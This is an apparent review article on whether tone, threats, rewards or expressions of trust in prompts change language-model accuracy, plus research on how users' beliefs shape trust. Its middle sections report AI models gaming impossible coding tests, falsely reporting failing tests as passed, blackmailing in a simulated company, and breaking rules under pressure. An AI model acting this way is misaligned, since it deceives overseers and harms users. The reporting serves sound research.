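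The July experiment changed the openings, their length and the instruction about reasoning at once, so we can't tell which change shrank the effect. The instruction to reason probably did most to raise the scores. With neutral prompts, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 88.3% for Flash Lite and from 81.3% to 87.8% for GPT-4o. For these two models, a user would gain more by asking the model to show its reasoning than by choosing the right tone.

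Tone may still have a small effect. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that Flash Lite got right with the neutral opening and wrong with the rude one. It got 17 more questions right overall with the neutral opening, so there must have been eight others that it got right only with the rude one. If tone made no difference, a split as uneven as 25 to 8 would occur about once in 200 tries. But the gap between rude and neutral is the widest among the 21 possible pairs of tones, and the widest of 21 gaps will often look impressive by chance.

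In about 20 of the 25 cases, the rude prompt led Flash Lite to a plausible wrong option, often through a shortcut. On a physics question about a launch from a moving truck, the model worked through the full calculation in 10,358 tokens and got it right after the neutral opening, but after the rude one it applied a standard formula, dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant and got the answer wrong in 435 tokens.

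The length of the answers changed much more than their accuracy. In the largest difference Kumar and Dobariya report, Flash Lite's answers to the neutral prompt were on average 44.3% shorter than its answers to the polite one, which means the polite prompt produced about 80% more text. Customers who connect to these models through software usually pay by the token, so longer answers cost them more.

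But some of this effect has little to do with tone. The rude opening included an instruction not to "give any extra text", the very rude one included a ban on "useless commentary", and the neutral one included a request for a single letter. The polite opening included a request to evaluate the question "carefully". A polite request for brevity might have shortened the answers as much.

*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) also looks at length, but uses conversations about recipes instead of exam questions. In 18,000 generated conversations, language models played users asking for help with a recipe in one of five styles, from extremely polite to impolite, and three models answered them. According to a summary in *No Universal Courtesy*, friendly, chatty users got longer answers with less information per word, and impolite users also got wordy, inefficient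 answers.

Thanking a model also uses energy, since each thank-you sent as a separate message makes it generate another reply. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) measures this energy, which grows with the length of the reply. A few extra words hardly matter for the accountant, but a longer answer is not necessarily a more careful one.

### Other models, languages and kinds of work

Research on the question goes back at least to *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin et al., 2024), which tested eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Yin and colleagues concluded that rude prompts often hurt performance and that extra courtesy does not reliably help. Dobariya and Kumar quote the paper's GPT-4 scores, which suggest that exact wording mattered more than politeness. The rudest prompt scored 76.5% and the politest 75.8%, but the third-rudest had the lowest score, 73.9%, and the fourth-rudest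 had the highest, 79.1%.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested openings from the first Penn State experiment on 1,446 exam questions in six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They ran each prompt ten times but averaged the runs into one score per question before comparing tones, which avoids counting repeats as new evidence.

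Only four of the 54 comparisons within individual subjects were statistically significant, and chance would produce two or three. All four were in philosophy or law. Neutral prompts beat very rude ones by two to three points in three of them, and beat very polite ones in the fourth. Including the results that were not significant, very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons, better in five and equally well in four. These comparisons overlap, so they are not independent, but they suggest that insults may make answers slightly worse. The October test with 50 questions found the opposite.

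The effect of tone may also depend on the language. For *No Universal Courtesy*, researchers in Delhi collected 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and scored them from 0 to 1. In English, plain commands did best, averaging 0.63 across the models, and friendly politeness did worst at 0.60. In Hindi, deferential requests did best. In Spanish, a blunt, challenging style did best for all five models.

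These scores measure qualities such as grammar, readability, conciseness and relevance, but not accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer can score well. The researchers also varied the tone of the earlier conversation. In English, all five models scored 1% to 11% higher after a polite exchange than after an impolite one. This effect may matter in long conversations, which single exam questions cannot test.

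*Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) tested three models on programming, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Neutral prompts had the highest average correctness score, 5.88 out of 10. Polite prompts scored 4.7% lower (about 0.3 points), and sarcastic ones 9% lower. Polite prompts also made the models 36.4% more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with the user. If that holds for agents, politeness could make an agent slightly less likely to tell the accountant that she has the date wrong. But these figures are averages over three very different models, so the effects on Claude Opus 4.6 may have been larger or smaller.

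In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, a much larger experiment, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models more than 1,500 programming tasks, with openings based on the ways people influence colleagues. Neither telling a model that they admired its skill nor asking for a favour as a friend made a significant difference to whether its code worked.

A user's mood seems to matter little as well. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short expressions of anger, happiness and four other emotions before questions from six standard tests. On school mathematics problems, no emotional opening changed a model's accuracy by more than 1.8 points, while rewording the problem lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. People who rewrite a request to make it polite often change its content too, and may then attribute the result to the politeness.

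Most of these models are now old, and many were small or cheap when the researchers tested them. The most recent leading model in any of the experiments is Claude Opus 4.6. A search up to early December 2026 found no tone test of today's leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, though one may exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano had the highest neutral scores in the May test, but tone barely affected the first and strongly affected the second, so general ability does not reliably predict how a newer model will respond. The experiments used exam questions, explanations, recipes and code, and none of them gave an agent an inbox to manage.

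### Why tone might change an answer

Tone may affect answers because a model reproduces associations from its training text. Deaconu and colleagues suggest that coercive language may appear there with short, task-focused replies, and formal language with structured, well-documented ones. If so, the effect of tone should differ between languages and be larger where the model has more freedom in how to answer.

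The contrast between Hindi and Spanish fits this explanation. So does Zhao and colleagues' finding that emotional openings had more varied effects on questions about social situations than on arithmetic. The coding experiment fits less well, because threatening openings made code less likely to work on short, self-contained problems but had no significant effect on the more open-ended task of repairing existing software.

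Tone could also affect accuracy by changing the length of the answer. Writing out intermediate steps often helps a model with hard problems, so a tone that cuts the steps short should cause errors on those problems and do little harm on easy ones. The truck question looks like an example. But the July averages do not show a general link between length and accuracy. GPT-4o was most accurate with the rude opening, which produced its shortest answers. Flash Lite wrote far more with the polite opening than with the neutral one but was no more accurate. If length were the main cause, fixing the number of steps should remove the effect of tone.

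The extra words might simply be a distraction. Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that a model cannot fully separate a question from the irrelevant text around it, because every word influences the output. In that case, praise, insults and small talk of the same length should lower scores by similar amounts, and a request with no opening should score best. The May results fit this only in part. The flattering and threatening openings were the longest and lowered Flash Lite's scores most, but it scored slightly higher with ordinary polite openings than with none. None of these experiments tested the idea directly by adding an irrelevant remark with no social content, such as a sentence about the weather.

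Dobariya and Kumar also speculate that threats trigger a model's safety training, which then interferes with the task. If so, the failures after a threat should be refusals and warnings rather than ordinary wrong answers, and a researcher could check this by reading the failed responses.

These explanations don't require the model to feel gratitude, and they can account for politeness helping in some tests and hurting in others. The best tone changed with the model, the language and the date, and flattery produced the lowest score in the Penn State series. If models worked harder for people who treat them well, polite prompts should do better fairly consistently, and flattery should at least do no harm. The results are therefore poor support for that idea, but they don't rule out that a particular phrase helps a particular model with a particular task.

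### Testing tone on one's own work

Everyday experience is a poor way to find out whether courtesy helps. The accountant's agent gets only about two of a week's 200 emails wrong. Even if courtesy halved that rate, she would need roughly 4,700 emails in each tone to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She can learn more from a planned test on harder cases, which she can run without letting the agent send anything.

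1. Collect at least 100 past requests, including plenty of awkward ones, and remove confidential details. Write down the correct outcome of each before running anything. A request to move an appointment might need the right client, the right date and no clash in the calendar.

2. Write a polite, a plain and a curt opening of about the same length, with two or three wordings of each. Keep instructions such as "be brief" or "check carefully" out of all of them. Add an irrelevant opening of the same length to test for distraction, and a version with no opening.

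3. Run every request with every opening, in random order and in a new conversation each time. Keep the model, its settings and the system prompt the same. Repeat each run a few times if the answers vary, then average the repeats into one score per request.

4. Decide in advance what difference would be large enough to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a method for noticing changes in a model's behaviour, fixes such limits before the test begins. It also compares two batches from the same model under the same conditions, where the true difference is zero. The accountant can do this by running the plain opening twice. If the two batches differ by three points, a three-point advantage for "please" means little.

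5. Hide the openings from whoever marks the results. Count serious mistakes, such as writing to the wrong client, separately from clumsy wording, and record the length of each answer.

6. Compare the tones request by request. Count how often polite succeeded where plain failed, and how often the reverse happened. If the result changes on ten requests out of 100, the error of the difference is about √(0.1 / 100), or three points, so only a gap of six points or more would stand out. With 400 requests and the same rate of change, the error falls to about 1.6 points.

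7. Try the winning opening on new requests before adopting it, and test again when the vendor changes the model.

The test also shows how often the agent fails on difficult requests, however they begin. That failure rate is more useful than the difference "please" makes for deciding whether the agent may send email without approval.

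## Testing whether trust, threats or rewards change a model's work

Some users go beyond courtesy and promise a model money, threaten to replace it or tell it that they trust it. These prompts are based on the beliefs that a model works for reward, fears punishment and does better work when trusted. Researchers can test them as they test politeness, by changing a sentence or two and comparing the results.

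### Tips, threats and a sick mother

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested rewards and threats at the Wharton business school, using two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a doctorate in the subject score about 65%. The second was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

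Each question appeared alone or with one of eight additions. Two offered tips of a thousand dollars and a trillion dollars. Three were threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. One said the answer was important for the user's career. Another was an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it got the question right in all 100 trials. The longest cast the model as an expert who desperately needed money for a mother's cancer treatment. Each model answered every version of every question 25 times.

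On average, the additions made little difference. Testing five models with eight additions gave 40 comparisons with the plain version on each set of questions. Five were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, compared with about two expected by chance on each. Fourteen of these 15 involved the two Gemini models, and the differences on GPQA were small.

The email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. This supports the idea that extra words can distract a model.

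The one notable gain came from the cancer story, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly ten points. This gain is hard to attribute to the billion-dollar reward in the story, because the model also read that it was an expert, that its predecessor had died for not validating its work, and that it should complete the task fully. A user who wants the same gain could start by asking the model to check its work.

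Results on single questions varied much more. The largest gain from an addition was 36 percentage points and the largest loss was 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. Chance probably explains part of this variation. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 attempts will differ by 36 points or more about once in 60 comparisons, and this experiment allowed nearly 12,000 comparisons.

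Some of the variation may be real, though. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose one of six emotional openings for each question. Its choices produced more reliable gains than using no opening or than the average fixed opening. But the program had learned from a large set of questions with known answers, on which the researchers had tried every opening, and a user with one new question doesn't have such data.

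Exam questions may also be a poor test of motivation, because a model answering one question has little opportunity to slack off. An agent working through a long task can stop early, skip a check or keep looking, so if trust or fear affects effort, the effect should be easier to see there.

### Two rival packages for coding agents

Programmers have turned the fear theory and the trust theory into packages of instructions for coding agents. The better known is PUA, named after Chinese internet slang that comes from "pick-up artist" and now also means emotional manipulation at work. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) reports that the project had more than 13,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The original belongs to the account tanweai, and EathonYan's *PUA Skill* is a copy that includes the documentation.

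The documentation lists three things the package does, and the first is that its rhetoric "makes AI afraid to give up". The Chinese version imitates the language of large Chinese technology companies, and the English version imitates an American performance improvement plan, the formal warning that often comes before dismissal. The package increases the pressure each time the agent fails.

| Failures in a row | What the agent reads | What it has to do |
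|---|---|---|
| Two | Another agent solved this in one try | Switch to a fundamentally different approach |
| Three | What is your underlying logic? | Search, read the source code and form three hypotheses |
| Four | A poor performance rating | Complete a seven-point checklist |
| Five or more | Other models can solve this, and you are about to "graduate" | Enter "desperation mode" |

Every threat up to the fourth failure therefore comes with sensible debugging advice. In the documentation's main example, an agent kept guessing at the cause of a fault until a user triggered the package. The agent then worked through the checklist, read the error messages word by word and found a log it had not looked at. The same checklist without the threats might also have led it to that log.

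The project's evidence is 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked on nine bug scenarios, once each with the package and once without. The pass rate was 100% either way. With the package, the agent made 50% more tool calls, ran 65% more checks and found 50% more hidden issues. In a review of a configuration file, it found all six problems instead of four, but took 75 seconds instead of 43. According to the documentation, this result was due to a "proactive initiative checklist".

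NoPUA is WUJI's reply to PUA. It keeps PUA's demands, such as exhausting all options and verifying assumptions, but replaces the threats with statements of trust in the agent's ability, autonomy and judgment. WUJI bases it on self-determination theory, a psychological theory which holds that people do better work when their motivation comes from within, and on research about teams whose members can admit mistakes without fear of punishment. WUJI reports that agents with NoPUA found 59% more hidden issues in a first study and 25% more in a second.

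The two packages rest on opposite theories of motivation, but their reported improvements are of the same kind. The simplest explanation is that the improvements come from their shared instructions to keep going, check the work and look beyond the immediate task. PUA also has an encouragement mode, which the documentation describes as "same rules, opposite vibes". Comparing that mode with the threatening one would be a fair test of fear against kindness, but the project's published figures only compare using the package with not using it.

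### Nine bugs

WUJI's March 2026 paper is the most direct attempt to test the trust theory. Both of its studies used one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and nine scenarios based on real bugs in one program of about 3,000 lines. The agent had to fix a particular bug in six scenarios and review part of the program for problems in the other three.

The first study ran each scenario once with NoPUA and once with only the task description. The second added a third condition, a prompt with PUA-style threats, and ran all nine scenarios five times in each condition. The table shows the second study's averages per run of all nine scenarios. The task description mentioned the "surface" issues but not the "hidden" ones.

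| Average per run | Task only | NoPUA (trust) | PUA-style (fear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation steps | 27.6 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Surface issues | 30.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| Hidden issues | 38.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

With NoPUA, agents took 74% more steps and found 25% more hidden issues than with the task alone. Both differences were statistically significant. WUJI concludes that trust makes agents investigate more deeply and that fear is "motivationally inert".

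The first problem is that agents in the trust condition received much more than trust. NoPUA includes a five-step debugging method, a four-level scheme for thinking about a problem, and principles from Daoist, Zen and Stoic philosophy. An agent that follows a five-step method will probably take more steps, whatever its attitude. The fear prompt was a string of slogans such as "Passive = fired", without PUA's seven-point checklist. The study therefore compared detailed instructions with a few threats. WUJI acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of the package's parts, and writes that "structure produces rigor", which is a different explanation from trust.

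The evidence that trust beats fear is also weak. NoPUA agents found 5.8 more hidden issues per run than agents with the fear prompt, but the p-value was 0.249, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The number of hidden issues varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 for NoPUA and 8.0 for the fear prompt, so the standard error of the difference is:

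SE = √( 3.4² / 5 + 8.0² / 5 ) ≈ 3.9

With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about two and a half standard errors each way, from four fewer hidden issues found with the trust prompt to about 16 more. NoPUA did lead to significantly more steps than the fear prompt, but the number of steps is the measure a debugging method is most likely to raise.

The conclusion that fear does nothing has a more basic flaw, because the test behind it could not have shown a significant effect however well the fear prompt worked. WUJI paired the five runs of the fear prompt with the five runs of the task alone and tested how consistently one side won. Even if the fear prompt had won all five pairs, the p-value would have been 1/16, or 0.0625, which is the chance of five coin tosses all landing the same way and is above the 0.05 threshold for significance. The comparison between NoPUA and the task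 alone used a different test, which could reach significance with five runs.

The summary table for the paper's first study is inconsistent. It lists 33 total issues found by NoPUA agents but 51 hidden ones, although its note defines the total as surface and hidden issues combined. The hidden count exceeds the total in all nine scenarios. The "total" column most likely counts only surface issues, since the total in the second study is the sum of the two. If so, NoPUA agents found more issues overall (84 against 71) but fewer of those in the task description (33 against 39).

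That would fit WUJI's main claim that trust makes an agent trade breadth for depth. But the second study did not reproduce this trade-off, because NoPUA agents found more of both surface and hidden issues. The paper also says that NoPUA found more hidden issues in every scenario of the first study, but its table shows a tie in the sixth, with five each.

WUJI designed NoPUA, chose the nine scenarios and decided which issues counted as hidden. For the first study, the paper describes scoring by manual review of each agent's full output and reports no second scorer. NoPUA's language is distinctive, so a reader could often guess which agent wrote a report. The count is also a weak measure of quality, because a trivial or mistaken issue adds as much to it as a serious one. WUJI acknowledges most of these limitations and calls for independent judges and tests of each component.

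The paper makes it plausible that adding NoPUA led Claude Sonnet 4 to investigate these nine bugs more thoroughly, so a programmer might reasonably try the package. But the result is not evidence that the agent responded to the trust.

### An experiment that would isolate trust

WUJI measured the effect of a whole package, which is the sum of two effects. If Y is the share of bugs an agent finds, then:

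Y(method and trust) − Y(neither) = [ Y(method and trust) − Y(method only) ] + [ Y(method only) − Y(neither) ]

The first bracket is the effect of trust, and the second is the effect of the debugging method. Measuring the effect of trust requires giving every agent the same method, tools, task and time limit, and changing only a sentence about motivation.

| Condition | The sentence that changes |
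|---|---|
| Trust | I have complete confidence in you and am glad you are here. |
| Threat | If you fail at this, I will replace you with another model. |
| Reward | If you succeed at this, I will pay you a large bonus. |
| Irrelevant | Our office moved to a new building near the river last spring. |
| None | (no sentence) |

Including the irrelevant sentence tests how much any extra text affects the model's work. The experiment should also use several wordings of each sentence, in case one phrase has an effect of its own.

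Sentences used to test the effect of trust, threats or rewards must not also contain advice or permission, which is hard to ensure. *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, then sent one of eight follow-up messages. The "pressure" message led to signs of cheating in 11 of 20 runs, and the "calm" one in none. But the pressure message also told the model that a "narrow shortcut is acceptable", while the calm one asked for the most truthful answer. A message that the project would lose its funding, which was closer to a pure threat, led to signs of cheating in only two runs.

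Usman's scoring had a similar problem. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "narrow shortcut", so a model could count as cheating by repeating the message. A stricter measure counted runs whose code passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and found three out of 20 under pressure. Usman concludes that explicit permission to take shortcuts matters more than stress.

To test trust fairly, researchers could plant known bugs in several programs and have agents report what they find. Someone would remove remarks such as "thank you for your confidence" from the reports, and then separate judges would mark them without knowing which sentence each agent had received. The judges should also count false alarms, because an agent that reports everything will find every bug.

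The number of bugs matters more than the number of runs, for the same reason that repeating 50 exam questions does not make them 500. If two prompts give different results on a fifth of the bugs, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference D is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.2 − D²) / D²

A difference of ten percentage points would take about 150 bugs, and one of five points more than 600. WUJI had nine scenarios.

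Deaconu and colleagues came closest to this design in their experiment on influence tactics. For each set of tasks, they changed the opening of the prompt, kept the request at the end nearly the same, and used automatic tests to check whether the code worked. One opening promised public credit. Another was an inspiring speech ending with "I believe you can", which is fairly close to an expression of trust. Neither made working code significantly more likely.

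The pressure prompts opened with an order, a promise to watch or review the work, and a warning of "very negative consequences". On the short problems where these prompts made code less likely to work, they also led to more warnings from a security scanner. Both effects were small. The models wrote each solution in one go, so the experiment does not show how trust or fear affects an agent that can decide when to stop.

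### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The most serious support for the folk theory comes from research on what happens inside a model. While a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in those numbers, called a direction, that goes with a particular concept, and measure how strongly it is present at any point in a text.

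In Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a team at Anthropic looked for directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character feels it. They then fed the stories back to the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion *e*, the direction is:

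v(e) = average activations in stories about e − average activations across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The remaining directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote about taking Tylenol for pain, the fear direction became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, although only the number in the message had changed.

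To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the model's activations while the model was working, or subtracted it. This is called steering:

steered activations = original activations + strength × v(e)

One experiment used programming tasks whose requirements the model could not meet honestly, though it could pass the tests with a trick. In an example described by The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude had to add up lists of numbers within an unrealistically short time. The "desperate" direction became stronger with each failure. Claude then identified a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and wrote code that passed the tests but did not solve the general problem.

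Steering the model to amplify "desperate" raised its rate of cheating from roughly 5% to roughly 70%, according to Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*, and amplifying "calm" lowered it. In a separate test set in a simulated company, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that amplifying "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and that steering the other way reduced it to zero.

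Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people experiencing an emotion. They stress that this does not imply that Claude feels anything. They explain that during training, a model needs some representation of desperation to predict what a desperate character will do next, and it may then use the same representation when it plays an assistant.

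The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that "emotion" is the right word. They argue that human emotions do more than influence what people say or choose. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the danger lasts. They see no such changes in Claude and think the researchers have found learned concepts of emotions rather than emotions themselves.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the directions track the model's situation. On this view, the direction for "desperate" responds when an agent has run out of options because people would describe that situation as desperate. Peiris's best evidence comes from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. In that model, amplifying positive emotions increased destructive actions, such as overstepping limits during a task, and amplifying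 negative emotions reduced them.

A later experiment supports both the link to cheating and Peiris's emphasis on the situation. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) built a direction for "this task is going badly" from stories about everyday jobs, such as baking and tuning pianos, which the model was told to write without emotional words. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B, the direction became stronger as the number of reported failures rose from one to about ten. It did not change when the researchers varied another number in the same sentence.

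On an impossible programming task, Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the "desperation" direction cut this to 64%, and subtracting the "going badly" direction cut it to 39%. On a different task, where Qwen normally cheated 41% of the time, adding desperation raised the rate to 83%. Subtracting twice as much of the "going badly" direction ended the cheating on the first task, but this was because the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed, which it did in 13 of 20 runs.

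### From a kind word to an internal direction

Researchers steered Claude and Qwen by changing the models' activations directly, at a strength they chose, while a user who is nice to a model can only add words to the prompt. For kind words to work in the same way, they would have to shift the activations in the right direction and far enough to matter, and that shift would have to improve the model's work.

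There is good evidence that users' messages change how active these directions are. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the directions just before Claude replied and found that their activity strongly predicted the emotional tone of the reply. They also found that an early remark can affect how the model processes later text. The "happy" direction was more active when a user wrote that a marriage had been going well than when the user wrote that it had been hard, even though the rest of the message was identical.

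But across eight test messages, the strength of the directions at the end of the user's message had little relation to their strength just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11), so the model does not simply take on the user's mood. One message told Claude that its last response was "completely unhelpful" and a waste of time. The "loving" direction rose before every reply, and the model seemed to prepare a calm answer to criticism. These results don't suggest that insults make the model respond resentfully.

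Hostility may have a larger effect than kindness. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction associated with pain in 25 open models. It became stronger when a user's message harmed the model, but not when the user described their own suffering, and kind messages left it near zero. When the researchers amplified it in a version of Qwen 2.5, the model answered factual questions as accurately as before but became much more likely to press buttons described as deleting a user's photos.

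A harder problem is that, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note, their doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before Qwen cheated. They conclude that natural changes in this direction probably account for only part of the cheating. The natural rise also came from repeated failure at a task, which is probably a stronger influence than a missing "please".

Usman measured models' internal activity and behaviour after different messages, and found that the two did not match. The message about urgency produced the largest internal change but signs of cheating in only three of 20 runs, while the message permitting shortcuts produced the smallest change and by far the most cheating. Usman took the internal readings from finished responses, so the readings may partly reflect what the models had already written. None of these experiments showed that a courteous sentence in the prompt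 caused a measured internal change that led to better work.

### The best case for the folk theory

A defender of the folk theory can now argue for it without claiming that models have feelings. People who feel trapped sometimes cut corners, and they have written about it at length. A model trained on that writing has learned to link feeling trapped with cutting corners, and researchers can strengthen or weaken that link by intervening inside the model. On this view, it is reasonable to expect an agent to respond to treatment as a person would, because it learned its behaviour from people.

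Evidence from agents under pressure fits this view. In *PropensityBench* (2025), agents had a permitted tool and a forbidden one, and were pressured with messages about such things as deadlines and scarce resources. As the pressure increased, they tried the permitted tool fewer times before using the forbidden one. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found that agents broke safety rules when they could no longer reach their goal while following them. Better reasoning made this worse, because the models used it to justify breaking the rules.

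There is also some evidence that kindness itself helps. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel and Liang (2026) tested prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity, and their results suggest that positive prompts lead to more accurate and less toxic answers. When Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities, being "trusted with something important to someone" scored far above formatting data into tables. If a model represents being trusted as good, trust could affect its work.

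Threats have not reliably helped in any of these experiments, and they sometimes do harm. A decent tone takes almost no effort, so a user who can't see inside the model might as well avoid language that people associate with desperation.

### The best case against it

The experiments that come closest to testing whether rewards, threats or expressions of trust improve a model's work have mostly found no improvement, contrary to what the folk theory predicts. Tips and threats made no meaningful difference to the average score on hard exam questions. Neither promising the model credit nor giving it an inspiring speech produced better code. The only study to report a large benefit from trust also supplied a debugging method.

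Nothing in the research on emotion concepts suggests that an agent builds up goodwill towards an employer and then works harder when nobody is looking. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current part of the text, and they found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. An insult may still affect a later reply, because Claude can look back at earlier parts of the same conversation. The evidence that Claude prefers being trusted comes from multiple-choice questions about activities, which did not measure how well Claude does them.

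Positive treatment may also have drawbacks. Patel and Liang found that positive prompts made models more sycophantic, and in Claude Mythos Preview, positive emotions led to more destructive actions. "Keep the agent happy" is therefore not a safe rule, even if emotion concepts do influence behaviour.

The "desperate" and "going badly" directions strengthened most clearly when the model failed at a task it could not complete. Jiang and Tang's agents also broke rules when the permitted route was closed. A user can often change these features of the task without any theory of motivation. PUA instead responds to repeated failure with more pressure and finally with "desperation mode".

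The case against is stronger for trust and rewards than for threats, but both sides support leaving threats out. The accountant's agent might face an impossible task if a client insists on an appointment this week and the calendar is full. Telling the agent how much she trusts it won't make a slot available, and an agent under pressure to find one might move another client without asking. She can instead tell it to report that no slot is free and stop, and keep changes to other clients' appointments at "act after approval".

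## How beliefs about a model's mind change trust and reliance

To study how beliefs about a model affect its users, researchers give people different ideas about the same system. They usually measure stated trust by asking people to rate the system on a scale. A few have also measured reliance, for example by counting how often people follow the system's advice.

### One chatbot, three motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave 310 people different accounts of what motivated a mental health chatbot. They told one group that it had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Each person then spent about half an hour with the chatbot, decided whether to recommend it to a friend, and rated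 it. About half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The rest talked to ELIZA, a much simpler rule-based program from the 1960s.

The 160 people who used GPT-3 gave these average ratings, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Told it cares | Told it has no motives | Told it is manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
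| I would recommend it to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| It often said things that did not make sense | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

The differences are statistically significant in every row but the last. People who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice almost a point higher than people who expected one without motives, although both groups used the same chatbot. But they didn't report significantly less nonsense. Believing the chatbot had good motives seems to have improved their general opinion of its work without hiding its obvious faults.

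For trust, the effect of the caring story is less certain than the table suggests. It raised the average by 0.54 points compared with the story about no motives. Each group had about 53 people, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the standard deviations in their supplementary tables, so the standard error of this gap is:

SE = √( 1.35² / 53 + 1.96² / 53 ) ≈ 0.33

A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.2 points, which includes zero. The gap between the caring and manipulative stories is much clearer, at 1.3 points. But the accountant is more likely to wonder whether her agent cares about her or wants nothing at all than whether it is caring or malicious.

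According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told that the chatbot cared believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Liu suggested that the warning about manipulation had made people form their own opinion.

The stories made no difference to how much people trusted ELIZA, which was plainly bad at its job. All three groups rated it about 2 out of 7 for trustworthiness and more than 6 for talking nonsense. Beliefs about a model's motives can affect trust more when the model is fluent, because its faults are harder to see.

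Beliefs about motives can also result from trust. The few ELIZA users who decided that it cared rated its trustworthiness at 3.1, compared with 1.9 among those who saw no motive. Since the stories had not affected trust in ELIZA, something else must explain this gap, such as a conversation that happened to go better or a more generous user. In the largest gap in the experiment, GPT-3 users who came away thinking the chatbot was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.2, and those who thought it manipulative rated it at 2.4, but a helpful conversation could have produced both the trust and the belief.

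The researchers also used two programs to score how positive each message was. Users who thought GPT-3 was manipulative wrote increasingly negative messages, and the chatbot's replies also became more negative. MIT News describes the opposite pattern among users who thought it was caring, but the evidence for that is weak. Those users' own messages showed no trend, and the chatbot's became significantly more positive according to only one of the two programs. Scientific American reports that ELIZA showed no such effect.

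Through this spiral, a user's belief about a model can change the model's answers by changing what the user types. However, the scores measured emotional tone, and a gloomier answer is not necessarily worse. The experiment as a whole measured stated trust and opinions of performance, and participants did not have to act on the chatbot's advice.

### Companion, tool or machine

People are more likely to pick up a general idea of what AI is from news and advertising than to hear a direct claim about the motives of the chatbot they are about to use. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such general ideas with three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools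 and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data.

In November 2024, 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, to 5.0, compared with 4.5 in the other groups. It also raised the average from 1.6 to 2.2 for a set of capacities that included emotions, free will and intentions. Ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, stayed near 1.1 in every group. Even people who watched the companion video mostly denied that models have feelings or intentions.

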